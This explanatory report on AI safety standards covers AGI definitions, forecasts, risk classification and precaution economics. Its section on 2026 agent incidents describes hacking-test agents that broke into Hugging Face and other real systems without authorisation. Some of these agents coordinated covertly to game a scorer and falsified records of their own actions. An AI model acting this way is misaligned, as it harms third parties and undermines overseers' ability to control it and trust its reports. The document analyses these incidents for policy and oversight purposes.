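# Safety and Security Standards for Advanced AI and AGI

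## Advanced AI, AGI and what a standard does

A safety or security standard for artificial intelligence (AI) is a stated requirement or procedure against which someone can check an AI product or the organisation that makes it. One standard might require a developer to test a model's hacking ability before releasing it. Another might set out how to protect the model's files from theft. Some standards are voluntary and some are law. Either way, their writers must decide what they cover and give outsiders a way to tell whether the developer has complied.

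*Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), the UK government's menu of practices for AI companies, says that observers with the same information should agree on whether a model has crossed a given threshold. This is a good test of whether a rule can be checked. Many terms used to describe advanced AI do badly on it, especially "artificial general intelligence" (AGI).

The broadest term is general-purpose AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, uses it for models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks. One example is a chatbot that writes code, summarises contracts and draws pictures, whereas a chess program is narrow AI. Developers build general-purpose models by running very large amounts of data through a network of simple connected units and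 adjusting the strengths of the connections, called weights, until the outputs improve. The finished model is essentially a long list of these weights, and anyone who copies the list can run the model. A system is the model plus the components around it, such as a chat window, content filters or a web browser.

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time. By October 2023, the UK government was already treating it separately in its policy. Governments gave this approach international backing days later in the Bletchley Declaration, issued at a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. They declared that particular safety risks arise at the frontier, and named misuse, control problems and cybersecurity. They also recognised AI's effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. Bengio and colleagues, whose reports grew out of the summit, nevertheless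 focused their 2026 edition on the frontier.

The term "frontier AI" appeals to rule-writers because it lets them focus on a few companies. The UK government argued that capability is the main driver of risk, so demanding practices need apply only to a very small number of companies. But the frontier moves, so a model that was frontier AI in 2023 no longer counts as such, even though it can still do everything it could do then. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposes in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that a standards body choose a set of benchmarks, update them regularly, and treat any model above certain scores as "Frontier-class". Outsiders could check whether a model met that definition, but someone would still have to keep choosing the benchmarks.

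### Which AGI?

AGI, in the loosest common sense, is AI that matches human ability across virtually all cognitive tasks. This definition leaves unclear which humans the AI must match and on how many tasks.

The position paper *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compares nine definitions of AGI and proposes a series of levels instead of a single threshold. It rates systems by their performance and by the range of non-physical tasks on which they sustain it. To reach a level, a general system must perform at that level on most cognitive tasks. Above the first level, the paper compares systems with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of people fluent in English.

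| Level | Performance on most cognitive tasks | Name for a general system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Emerging AGI |
| 2 | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Competent AGI |
| 3 | At least the 90th percentile | Expert AGI |
| 4 | At least the 99th percentile | Exceptional AGI |
| 5 | Better than every human | Artificial superintelligence |

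The team, at Google DeepMind, put the chatbots of 2023 on the first rung, a rating that is no guide to the systems of late 2026. The top rung is one definition of superintelligence. A slightly looser one, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains, appears in the work of Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*. (The White House uses "Super Intelligence" for AI of every kind, as in the accord that AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026.)

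Suppose a legislature required a licence to release an AGI. If it meant Competent AGI, which Morris and colleagues consider the best match for many earlier definitions, a system would need a licence once it equalled the median skilled adult on most tasks. If it used the definition in OpenAI's 2018 charter, the requirement would cover only "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which Morris and colleagues place two levels higher, at Exceptional AGI. The word "autonomous" also creates a loophole, because developers partly decide how much freedom a system has. A company could keep a person nominally in charge of a very capable system and argue that it did not need a licence.

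Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities the brain has. The word "all" matters because AI ability is "jagged", meaning that systems do well on some hard tasks and fail at easier ones. Under this definition, a single persistent weakness could keep an otherwise highly capable system outside the law. Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025), also at his company, use a lower threshold in *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, which refers to AI at least as capable as humans at "most" cognitive tasks.

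Hendrycks and colleagues tried to make AGI measurable. They define it as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they adapt psychological tests designed for people. Ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, count for 10% each, and 100% means AGI. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and zero for storing long-term memories. The score is out of date, but it illustrates a lasting problem with totals. As Hendrycks and colleagues point out, a system could score 90% overall and still have a kind of amnesia. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) draws the strict conclusion that the 2025 systems do not pass, because this kind of definition requires parity in every ability. It also notes that the definition leaves open whether it is enough for a system to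 perform well when someone prompts it.

OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly treated AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, a figure any auditor could confirm. Hendrycks and colleagues object that narrow products such as the iPhone also earn billions. A worse problem for a safety rule is that profit comes after deployment. A developer may run its strongest model in-house for months, and a thief may take it before the first sale. Morris and colleagues argue that the definition should depend on what a system can do, whether or not it is on the market.

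Even if people agreed on a definition of AGI, they would still need a way to test for it. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) find no clear framework for measuring progress and do not think existing benchmarks are sufficient. They see large gaps in the tests for learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking). They propose giving machines and people the same unpublished tasks under the same conditions, then plotting where the machine falls among the people in each of ten faculties. Their human sample would represent all adults with at least an upper secondary education. These adults would be easier to outperform than the skilled adults Morris and colleagues use for comparison, so a system could score above the median of the first group but below that of the second.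 The result would also depend on the tools available to the model.

AI could become dangerous before AGI arrives. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could come before or after AGI, including AI that can engineer a pandemic pathogen and AI that can run a sophisticated cyber campaign against a power grid. A legislator worried about pathogens would do better to have models tested for help with pathogens than to rely on a definition of AGI. If rules should refer to AGI at all, the reason is its breadth. Morris and colleagues expect the most extreme risks mainly at the top two levels of their scale, where a system can outperform its operators across a broad range of tasks and might deceive them.

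Lawmakers have nonetheless started using the term AGI. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, of the Institute for Law & AI, report that the US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires a Pentagon committee to form policy on evaluating and governing advanced AI and AGI. AGORA's database entry *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) gives 1 April 2026 as the deadline for setting up the committee and 31 January 2027 for its report to Congress. A 2025 Senate bill with a similar committee, in the copy on congress.wiki, defined AGI by its "potential to match or exceed human intelligence" across most cognitive tasks, but officials could easily disagree about whether a system has that potential.

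### How near AGI may be

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is well beyond most definitions of AGI and close to superintelligence.

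The forecast, which the AI Futures Project published on 10 November 2026, relies most heavily on an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI itself contributed a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. Progress was faster than the model predicted, which is alarming but also a reason to be careful with its next forecast. Their simpler extrapolations, not all of which depend on the model, mostly give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They wrote quickly and warn of possible errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusions. In the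 same post, they also campaign for a pause or a substantial slowing of frontier development.

The recent record of AI predictions gives some reason to take forecasts that AGI is near seriously. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that the public, AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with the best records on geopolitical questions) had all expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18. Hassabis, one such leader, thinks AGI is probably a few years away. This evidence doesn't establish a date. But if Lifland and colleagues are right, Congress will receive its report on AGI policy at the start of the year in which AI overtakes the best human AI researchers, and committees often take years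 to agree on a single technical standard.

### Known and emerging risks

A known risk is one whose harms people have documented well enough to estimate and manage from experience. Bengio and colleagues use "emerging risk" to mean one that arises at the frontier of AI capability. This distinction is not the same as the one between current AI and AGI.

Cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control are all listed as emerging risks, but the evidence available to standard-setters differs greatly among them. Criminal groups and attackers with links to states already use general-purpose AI in their cyber operations, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. It remains uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more. The evidence on biological weapons is thinner. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests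 could not rule out that the models would help a novice build such a weapon. For loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, Bengio and colleagues rely much more on laboratory studies, modelling and theory.

AGI would pose the ordinary risks of AI to a greater or lesser degree. Morris and colleagues suggest that Expert AGI would probably make fewer errors on tasks than weaker systems do, but would displace more workers. The "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting until action may come too late, already applies to products on sale.

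### Safety, security and the force of a standard

Safety means preventing harm from the system, whether the cause is a malfunction or a malicious user. Security means protecting the system from theft, tampering and unauthorised access. A perfectly secure model can still give dangerous medical advice, but safety depends more on security than the reverse. Dragan and colleagues note that attackers with raw access to a model's weights can bypass its safety guardrails, and the UK government made a similar point about models that leak before the developer has applied important safeguards. A developer's promise to refuse requests for weapon designs therefore offers little protection if someone can steal the weights.

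The instruments that carry such requirements differ mainly in who writes them and what happens to those who ignore them:

- A technical standard sets out a specification or procedure in detail, for instance how to run a test. Specialists usually write it, and by itself it binds nobody.
- A company policy binds the company that wrote it, for as long as the company keeps it. Twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, by Bengio and colleagues' count. These mostly take an if-then form: if a model reaches a certain ability, then the developer will apply certain safeguards.
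- A code of practice describes good conduct for a whole industry, often as a way of meeting a broader legal duty.
- A law imposes duties whether or not the developer agrees, and a regulator or court can enforce them.

Official documents are not always binding. The UK government's 2023 menu of practices covered nine areas, from evaluating models to controlling training data, and stated that none was mandatory. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that most AI risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legal requirements.

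A voluntary standard can acquire legal force in several ways. A legislature can copy it into a statute, or accept compliance with it as evidence that a company has met a more general duty. A government department can write it into its contracts, which makes it binding on suppliers. Hassabis proposes that the United States move from voluntary to mandatory review in stages. Industry would provide most of the funding for a standards body under federal oversight, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises American brokers. Developers would at first volunteer their frontier models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the testing procedure had proved effective and robust, passing it would become a condition of deploying a frontier model in the American market. This would let regulators learn from a trial before they compel anyone, but they would have to rely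 on developers' goodwill until then. Hassabis does not specify who would decide whether the procedure was effective and robust, or how.

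## How the risks of current AI and of AGI differ

Hassabis's plan to begin with voluntary review suits some risks better than others. Regulators can reasonably rely on learning from early failures if a company can withdraw a faulty product and compensate its customers, but not if the first failure might be a pandemic. The writers of a standard therefore need to classify a risk before they choose a remedy. They can ask what evidence exists, how often harm occurs, how bad the worst case is, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether the cause is a person, an error or the system's own behaviour.

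### Sorting a risk

The right response to a harm depends partly on how often it occurs and whether it can be undone. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) recommend rapid containment for frequent, fast-spreading harms and steady monitoring for those that build up slowly. For harms that could be widespread and hard to undo, they want developers to test for dangerous abilities before release and to keep a way of shutting the system down.

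Different causes of harm require different safeguards. If someone uses an AI system for fraud, the company can ban them or call the police. If the system makes errors, the company can find many of them by testing, because a system that is merely faulty does not hide its faults. Testing is less reliable when the system's own behaviour is the problem. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so testers could miss a dangerous ability. This matters most for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human involvement.

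The entries below are rough answers for six prominent risks. Nobody has measured the worst cases, so those entries are judgements about what is plausible.

| Risk | Evidence | How often harm occurs | Plausible worst case | Reversible? | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deepfakes | Many documented cases, few statistics | Often | Ruined victims; general distrust of genuine recordings | Money sometimes, fake images rarely | A person |
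| Unreliable output | Many documented cases | Constantly, mostly with minor harm | Deaths or a major power cut after an unchecked error | Usually, if someone notices in time | An error |
| Cyberattack | Use by criminals and state-linked groups; break-ins by agents in 2026 | Regularly, at an unknown rate | Long failure of power, water or hospitals | Services yes, stolen data no | A person or the system's own behaviour |
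| Biological misuse | Mainly tests of how far models could help novices | No reliable estimate | A pandemic | No | A person |
| Labour disruption | Early and mixed | Gradual, so hard to count | Lasting falls in employment and wages | Slowly | Many employers' separate decisions |
| Loss of control | Laboratory studies; agent incidents in 2026 | Several partial cases in 2026 | Permanent loss of human control | Partial cases yes, the worst case no | The system's own behaviour |

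Bengio and colleagues found that the use of AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images is well documented, but that there is little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are. So a regulator can justify a rule against deepfake fraud but may be unable to tell whether it works.

Errors are far more common. Models still invent facts, write faulty code and give misleading advice. Most of these errors are easy to correct. According to Bengio and colleagues, existing techniques reduce the failure rate, but not enough for many high-stakes uses. Errors by agents are riskier because they can do damage before anyone can step in.

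A low number of biological weapons incidents offers little reassurance, because a single one could be catastrophic. Models can provide details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. It is much harder to assess how much practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, still hinder someone with that information.

Evidence of AI's effect on jobs is mixed. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence runs to December 2025, found no effect on total employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. In May 2026 the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, cited the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that unemployment was below 5% and that employment and pay were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. These findings could both be true, since national averages can hide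 a fall in hiring among the young. The situation is still changing, and neither finding is a forecast.

The risks of cyberattack and loss of control have changed most since Bengio and colleagues finished their work. They judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control. By the following summer, AI agents had broken into several real computer systems without authorisation.

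### Google DeepMind's four areas of risk

Labour disruption fits none of the three causes neatly. An employer who replaces a clerk with software has neither attacked anyone nor made an error, and the software does what the employer wants. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, have a place for such cases. Their Google DeepMind paper divides the routes to harm into four areas, chosen because each calls for different safeguards:

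- Misuse occurs when a user deliberately has the system cause harm that its developer did not intend. A hacker might use it to attack critical infrastructure.
- Misalignment occurs when the system itself knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. It might give confident answers that survive human checking even though it has learned that they are wrong.
- Mistakes occur when the system causes harm without knowing that it will. An agent running a power grid might overload a line because it lacked the information that the line needed maintenance.
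- Structural risks arise when many people, organisations or AI systems interact, and no change to a single person or system would have prevented the harm.

Shah and colleagues use the word "knowingly" very broadly. It covers a bias that a model has absorbed in training and applies as if by instinct, as well as harm that a model makes no attempt to hide. A misaligned system therefore need not have a secret plan, let alone consciousness. But an outsider who sees only the damage may be unable to tell misalignment from a mistake, because that usually requires records of how the system arrived at its action.

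The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues leave out mistakes because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged releases, has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and they expect it to work about as well for AI. They leave out structural risks because a developer can do little about them alone. That is reasonable for a company's research plan, but a government can't use the same reason to leave structural risks such as unemployment to others.

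The areas also overlap. In one of the paper's examples, a misaligned system enlists a human criminal to help it steal its own weights, which combines misalignment with misuse. A standard that assigned each incident to only one area would miss either the misalignment or the misuse in this case.

Shah and colleagues point out that the four areas of risk apply to AI in general, not only to AGI, and today's chatbots already provide examples of misuse and mistakes. Their paper is about AGI because it considers harm large enough to damage humanity as a whole, and because it assumes a system at the level of Exceptional AGI, the fourth of Morris and colleagues' five levels. Shah and colleagues argue that developers can't wait for harm on that scale to happen before deciding how to prevent it.

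### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a string of data as proof. Some tasks were accidentally impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but some, mostly those given impossible tasks, looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages.

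*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. The researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, had access to the messages and to about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The group gained the ability to run its own code on the company's servers. The agents seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

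The agents' written reasoning makes this look like misalignment rather than a mistake. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway because it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". At least a fifth of the agents in the transcripts showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their own actions. About 7% managed it in places, though every case that Wijk and colleagues saw was a small-scale trial.

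The agents also did things together that they probably could not have done alone. Some handed out assignments, and others gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the group. The attack still wasn't a structural risk in Shah and colleagues' sense, because better isolation at one company could have prevented it.

When Hugging Face reported the attack to the FBI, it did not yet know who or what was behind it, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026). The victim of an attack may therefore be unable to tell whether a person or the AI system's own behaviour caused it, and a reporting rule that requires the victim to state the cause would fail in the cases where it is most needed.

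In June, an OpenAI agent had already broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and accessed public and non-public files, as Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. The agent was working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026), rather than a test in which hacking would be expected. The Australian public learned of the breach in September, and Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, describes officials as furious that OpenAI had taken months to disclose it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and texts that show there were also delays in Canberra.

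Anthropic found its own cases by searching about 141,000 old transcripts. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published nine days after OpenAI first disclosed its breakout, described three occasions on which a Claude model reached the internet during a hacking test and then entered a real organisation's systems without permission. The search missed another batch of transcripts, in which Anthropic discovered a fourth case in August. That break-in had happened in January and gone unnoticed for about seven months. The number of known incidents is therefore a minimum, and it will depend on how hard companies look.

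These models had fewer restrictions than a commercial product would have. Anthropic explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it deliberately ran them without their usual cyber safeguards, and that a configuration error in a third party's test environment gave the models in the first three cases internet access. The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident from its own testing, in which it intentionally put Claude Mythos 5 online and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* identifies Mythos 5 as the model whose recklessness most concerns Anthropic.

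Unauthorised access, covert coordination, tampering with records, and action against a developer's known wishes are all elements of loss of control. They were once confined to theory and the laboratory, but have now occurred in working AI systems connected to the real world and harmed third parties.

The July attack was a long way from AGI, or from a permanent loss of control. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July. (The compromise of OpenAI's own systems lasted longer, but Wijk and colleagues did not examine it.) The agents were trying to get a good score on a test, and nothing in the investigation suggests that they sought power or had any aim that would outlast the task. They also misjudged their situation badly. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce any flag they needed, but they didn't use the method because they assumed the scorer would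 check how they had obtained the flag. In effect, 700 agents attacked another company to get round a check that OpenAI had never switched on.

The investigation was also limited. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information, though they report no redactions that affected their conclusions other than those they note. Their agreement with the company excluded three questions that are important for AGI: whether the behaviour is part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training produced the behaviour. Without an answer to the third question, it is hard to predict whether more capable models will behave better because they understand what people want, or will only be better at avoiding detection.

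### What AGI would change

As AI systems become more autonomous, people approve fewer of their individual steps. When someone reads every draft or confirms every payment, most harm can happen only after a human decision. As people hand over longer tasks, the system's own behaviour accounts for more of the risk. Shah and colleagues see no fundamental barrier that would stop AI at the human level, and they expect oversight to become harder as the gap in ability between a system and its overseer widens. They plan to use other AI systems to help check sufficiently powerful ones.

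The agents examined in the Hugging Face investigation, for example, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or over 500 an hour. No team of people could have read them as they arrived. Even afterwards, three investigators had to give much of the analysis to other AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and used about $400,000 of computing credits in six days. The agents they were investigating dated from mid-2026, and their task had gone wrong by accident.

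The ease of copying software adds to the problem of speed. Deploying a brilliant but unscrupulous model may be like hiring thousands of engineers who all have the same flaw. Copies can also share discoveries. After one agent found a way into Hugging Face and a second reproduced it, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and joined the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the message board for at least four hours took part. Shah and colleagues argue that AI with only human abilities could produce results beyond anything people achieve if it ran fast enough and in large enough numbers.

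AI that improves AI would make safety and security standards harder to apply. The concern is a loop in which AI systems take over part of AI research, the research produces more efficient systems and more of them, and those systems do still more of the research. Shah and colleagues consider this plausible, based on economists' models of growth. The loop may have begun already, if Lifland and colleagues are right about Anthropic. In a fast loop, developers and governments would have very little time to notice a new problem and respond. Evidence would also go out of date faster, so a safety test from the spring might reveal little about the model in use by autumn.

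Shah and colleagues rely on one reassuring assumption, which they call continuity. They expect no large, sudden jumps in ability as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually. If that holds, developers can test their safeguards on each generation of models and correct them before the next. But progress could still be fast if these inputs grow quickly. If AI systems that do research multiply the research effort tenfold in a year, ten years' worth of gradual steps could arrive in that year, and a standards committee that meets quarterly would miss most of them.

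These features would affect the six risks unevenly. The nature of fraud would stay the same, though AGI might greatly increase the amount of it. Biological misuse, cyberattack and loss of control would change most, because a more capable system could make the worst case worse, while speed and copying would leave less time to stop it. Compared with current AI, AGI would reduce the chance of correcting harms more than it would change the kinds of harm possible.

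### Is it only a difference of degree?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think even this overstates the contrast. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades and which people managed to control. They expect AI to become much more capable, but doubt that capability translates quickly into power over the world, because companies have to build products, change how they work and satisfy regulators before a new ability has much effect.

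Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be adopted slowly where errors can do serious harm, partly because of safety concerns. They give the example of a tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, by which time the doctor evidently suspected an infection. In their view, a system would have to work well in minor roles before anyone trusted it with important ones, so one that ignored common sense would fail early. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible broke traffic laws on the way, its owner would switch it off long before putting it in charge of a factory.

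They also doubt that developers can make a model impossible to misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or a scam. They would put the main defences outside the model, in spam filters, secure browsers and trained staff, and they think these would also help against a misaligned system. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that further research could settle the matter, as more measurements did for an asteroid that briefly seemed to have a 2% chance of hitting the Earth.

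The AI Futures Project, which published Lifland and colleagues' forecast, disagrees with nearly all of this. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption, not the most careful. Hospitals were slow to buy sepsis software, but one survey found that 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. The paper argues that AI companies matter even more, because they can use a new model for research as soon as it works. It accepts that progress will be continuous, but argues that continuous progress can still be dangerous.

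The two sides partly agree about defences. The AI Futures Project accepts that monitoring and access controls are valuable while AI is near human level. But it objects that ordinary cybersecurity assumes that the opponent has limited resources and that the defender has some tools it can fully trust. Both assumptions could fail against a system much more capable than its guards. Intelligence agencies face a similar problem, and they put great effort into making sure their own agents are loyal.

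The project also rejects the category of speculative risk. Narayanan and Kapoor had offered nuclear war as a risk that is not speculative, yet forecasters disagree widely about that too. On the prediction site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for the probability of a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. The project adds that in early 2020 some people dismissed the possibility of a COVID-19 pandemic because it depended on unproven assumptions. This is a fair warning against treating uncertainty as safety, but a weaker argument for any particular forecast, since plenty of alarming scenarios that rest on unproven assumptions never happen.

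Kapoor and Narayanan clarified in May 2026 that their argument about slow adoption applies to jobs and the economy but not to misuse, because an attacker does not have to reorganise a company before causing harm. For misuse, they think the outcome depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares.

The incidents that came to light that summer gave each side some support. The weak points were familiar, including login credentials exposed on the internet, a badly isolated software store and a misconfigured test, and competent security work could have prevented much of the damage. "Normal accident", the phrase in the Foundation for American Innovation's title, is the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for a failure that complex, tightly connected systems make almost inevitable. One of the investigators nevertheless calls the attack a major warning shot,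 and possibly the last, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

Narayanan and Kapoor's "normal technology" view relies on early tests to catch bad behaviour before a system can do serious harm. The fact hardest to reconcile with this view is that the break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic did their harm during tests. The Hugging Face agents also had enough common sense to see that they were exceeding their task. Testing a system in minor roles first protects the public only if the developer can contain it during the tests.

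If a speculative risk is one that observation might reduce to zero, the observations of 2026 suggest that small-scale misalignment is not speculative. They leave open whether catastrophic misalignment is. The catastrophic risk depends largely on whether AI research starts to move faster than people can test the systems it produces, and a break-in at Hugging Face can't show whether that will happen.

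## Deciding when to act on a risk that is not yet proven

An insurer can price a young driver's policy because thousands of similar drivers have already had accidents. Nuclear regulators have far fewer accidents to count, but engineers can model how a reactor's parts fail. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, report that American operators must show that each reactor's risk of failure stays below one in 10,000 per year. For the worst risks from AI, regulators have neither accident records nor such a model, and if they wait for the records, they may act too late.

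The evidence dilemma, as Bengio and colleagues explain it, is that AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess, and a government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work. The dilemma is much milder for a known risk such as fraud. If a regulator waits a year, more people lose money, but the regulator learns from their cases and can still write a better rule.

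### Reasons to act early

Regulators have often learned from disasters. The United States passed a law on the safety of federal dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam failed, and Behrens and Özcan found the same pattern in several other high-risk industries. Learning this way means that harm happens before regulators act. It works for dams, because one failure leaves the others standing, but not for irreversible harm on a global scale.

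Some safeguards also become much harder to add later. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) gives the example of the internet, whose first designers served a small community whose members trusted one another. Researchers were already writing about weak computer security in the 1970s. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student who wanted to count the machines on the network, released a program that copied itself out of control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. A court convicted Morris, but the weaknesses remained because so much already depended on the original design. The comparison is imperfect, since AI developers have more control over testing and release than the internet's designers had.

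In principle, liability could prompt many of the needed precautions without anyone having to predict the risk, because a company that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it. But a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company with $50 billion in assets has a 2% chance of causing $1,000 billion in damage. The expected damage (the probability multiplied by the loss) is $20 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $1 billion, because it goes bankrupt after paying the first $50 billion. A precaution that halved the risk would reduce the expected damage by $10 billion but the company's expected loss by only $0.5 billion. If the precaution cost $2 billion, a company that considered only its own finances wouldn't buy it. Compulsory insurance would help, but only up to the amount that insurers could pay.

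Courts are also slow. The US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964, but the main settlement between the tobacco companies and the states came in 1998, after generations of smokers had died. The companies did have reason to fear the courts, since the settlement cost them an estimated $200–240 billion over its first 25 years. With AI, it is also difficult to prove what caused the harm, which Narayanan and Kapoor name as a limitation of liability in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

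### Reasons to wait

Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless think liability suits AI better than rules that depend on predicting its risks. They worry that early rules lock in categories that later prove wrong. For instance, a law might label all AI used in insurance "high-risk", even though some programs decide claims and others only read scanned forms. The label would burden both kinds, and companies would organise their products around it.

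A restriction can also deprive people of benefits they never find out about. Nobody can reliably estimate the value of the medicines or businesses that a rule prevents. Some restrictions might even make the danger worse. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if governments allowed only a few companies to build powerful models, much of the economy would depend on the same models and share their flaws, and fewer outsiders could do safety research.

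People who favour early action often appeal to the precautionary principle, which has a weak and a strong version. Under the weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Under a strong version, a developer must show that a product is safe before selling it. Behrens and Özcan found a similar requirement in the nuclear, food, drug and aviation industries, where governments commonly set the acceptable level of risk and companies have to show that they meet it.

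Neither version settles what to do about AI, so someone still has to compare the consequences of restricting it with those of allowing it. The weak version does not specify how likely the damage must be or what counts as cost-effective. The strong version is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which has no single use for which its maker could prove it safe. It can also lead regulators to count the harm from approving a product but not the harm from refusing it.

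### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI catastrophe would cause $1 trillion in damage, and that acting early would avert 50% of the loss while acting late would avert 10%. The decision about when to act depends partly on the size of the loss and on how much of it early and late action would each avert.

If the probability of the catastrophe is 2%, the expected loss is $20 billion. Early action averts $10 billion of that and late action $2 billion, so acting early is worth $8 billion more. If the probability is 0.1%, the expected loss is $1 billion and acting early is worth $0.4 billion more.

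If early action costs $4 billion and late action relies on emergency powers that cost almost nothing to keep, acting early is worth the money at a probability of 2% but not at 0.1%. The break-even probability is 1%, where the expected advantage of acting early equals its $4 billion cost. A sweeping restriction that cost $40 billion and averted no more of the loss would need a probability of 10%, while a rule that achieved the same for $0.4 billion would need only 0.1%. A government can therefore set different standards of proof for different measures and adopt a cheap, effective rule on much weaker evidence.

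Waiting is more attractive if it brings better information. Suppose a study has one chance in five of finding that the danger is serious, which would raise the probability from 2% to 10%, and four chances in five of ruling it out. If the study finishes while early action is still possible, the government can spend its $4 billion only if the study finds serious danger. At the original 2% probability, the choices compare as follows.

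| Choice | Expected loss averted | Expected cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act early without the study | $10 billion | $4 billion | $6 billion |
| Wait and act late | $2 billion | Almost nothing | $2 billion |
| Wait for the study, then act early if needed | $10 billion | $0.8 billion | $9.2 billion |

The study is worth waiting for only if it finishes soon enough for the government to act effectively on the result. If it finished too late for early action, the outcome would be the one in the second row, $2 billion. If the delay only made the action less effective, waiting would still be the best choice as long as the action could avert more than 34% of the loss. So an official who proposes to wait for evidence should be able to say what evidence is coming, when it will come and what the government could still do by then.

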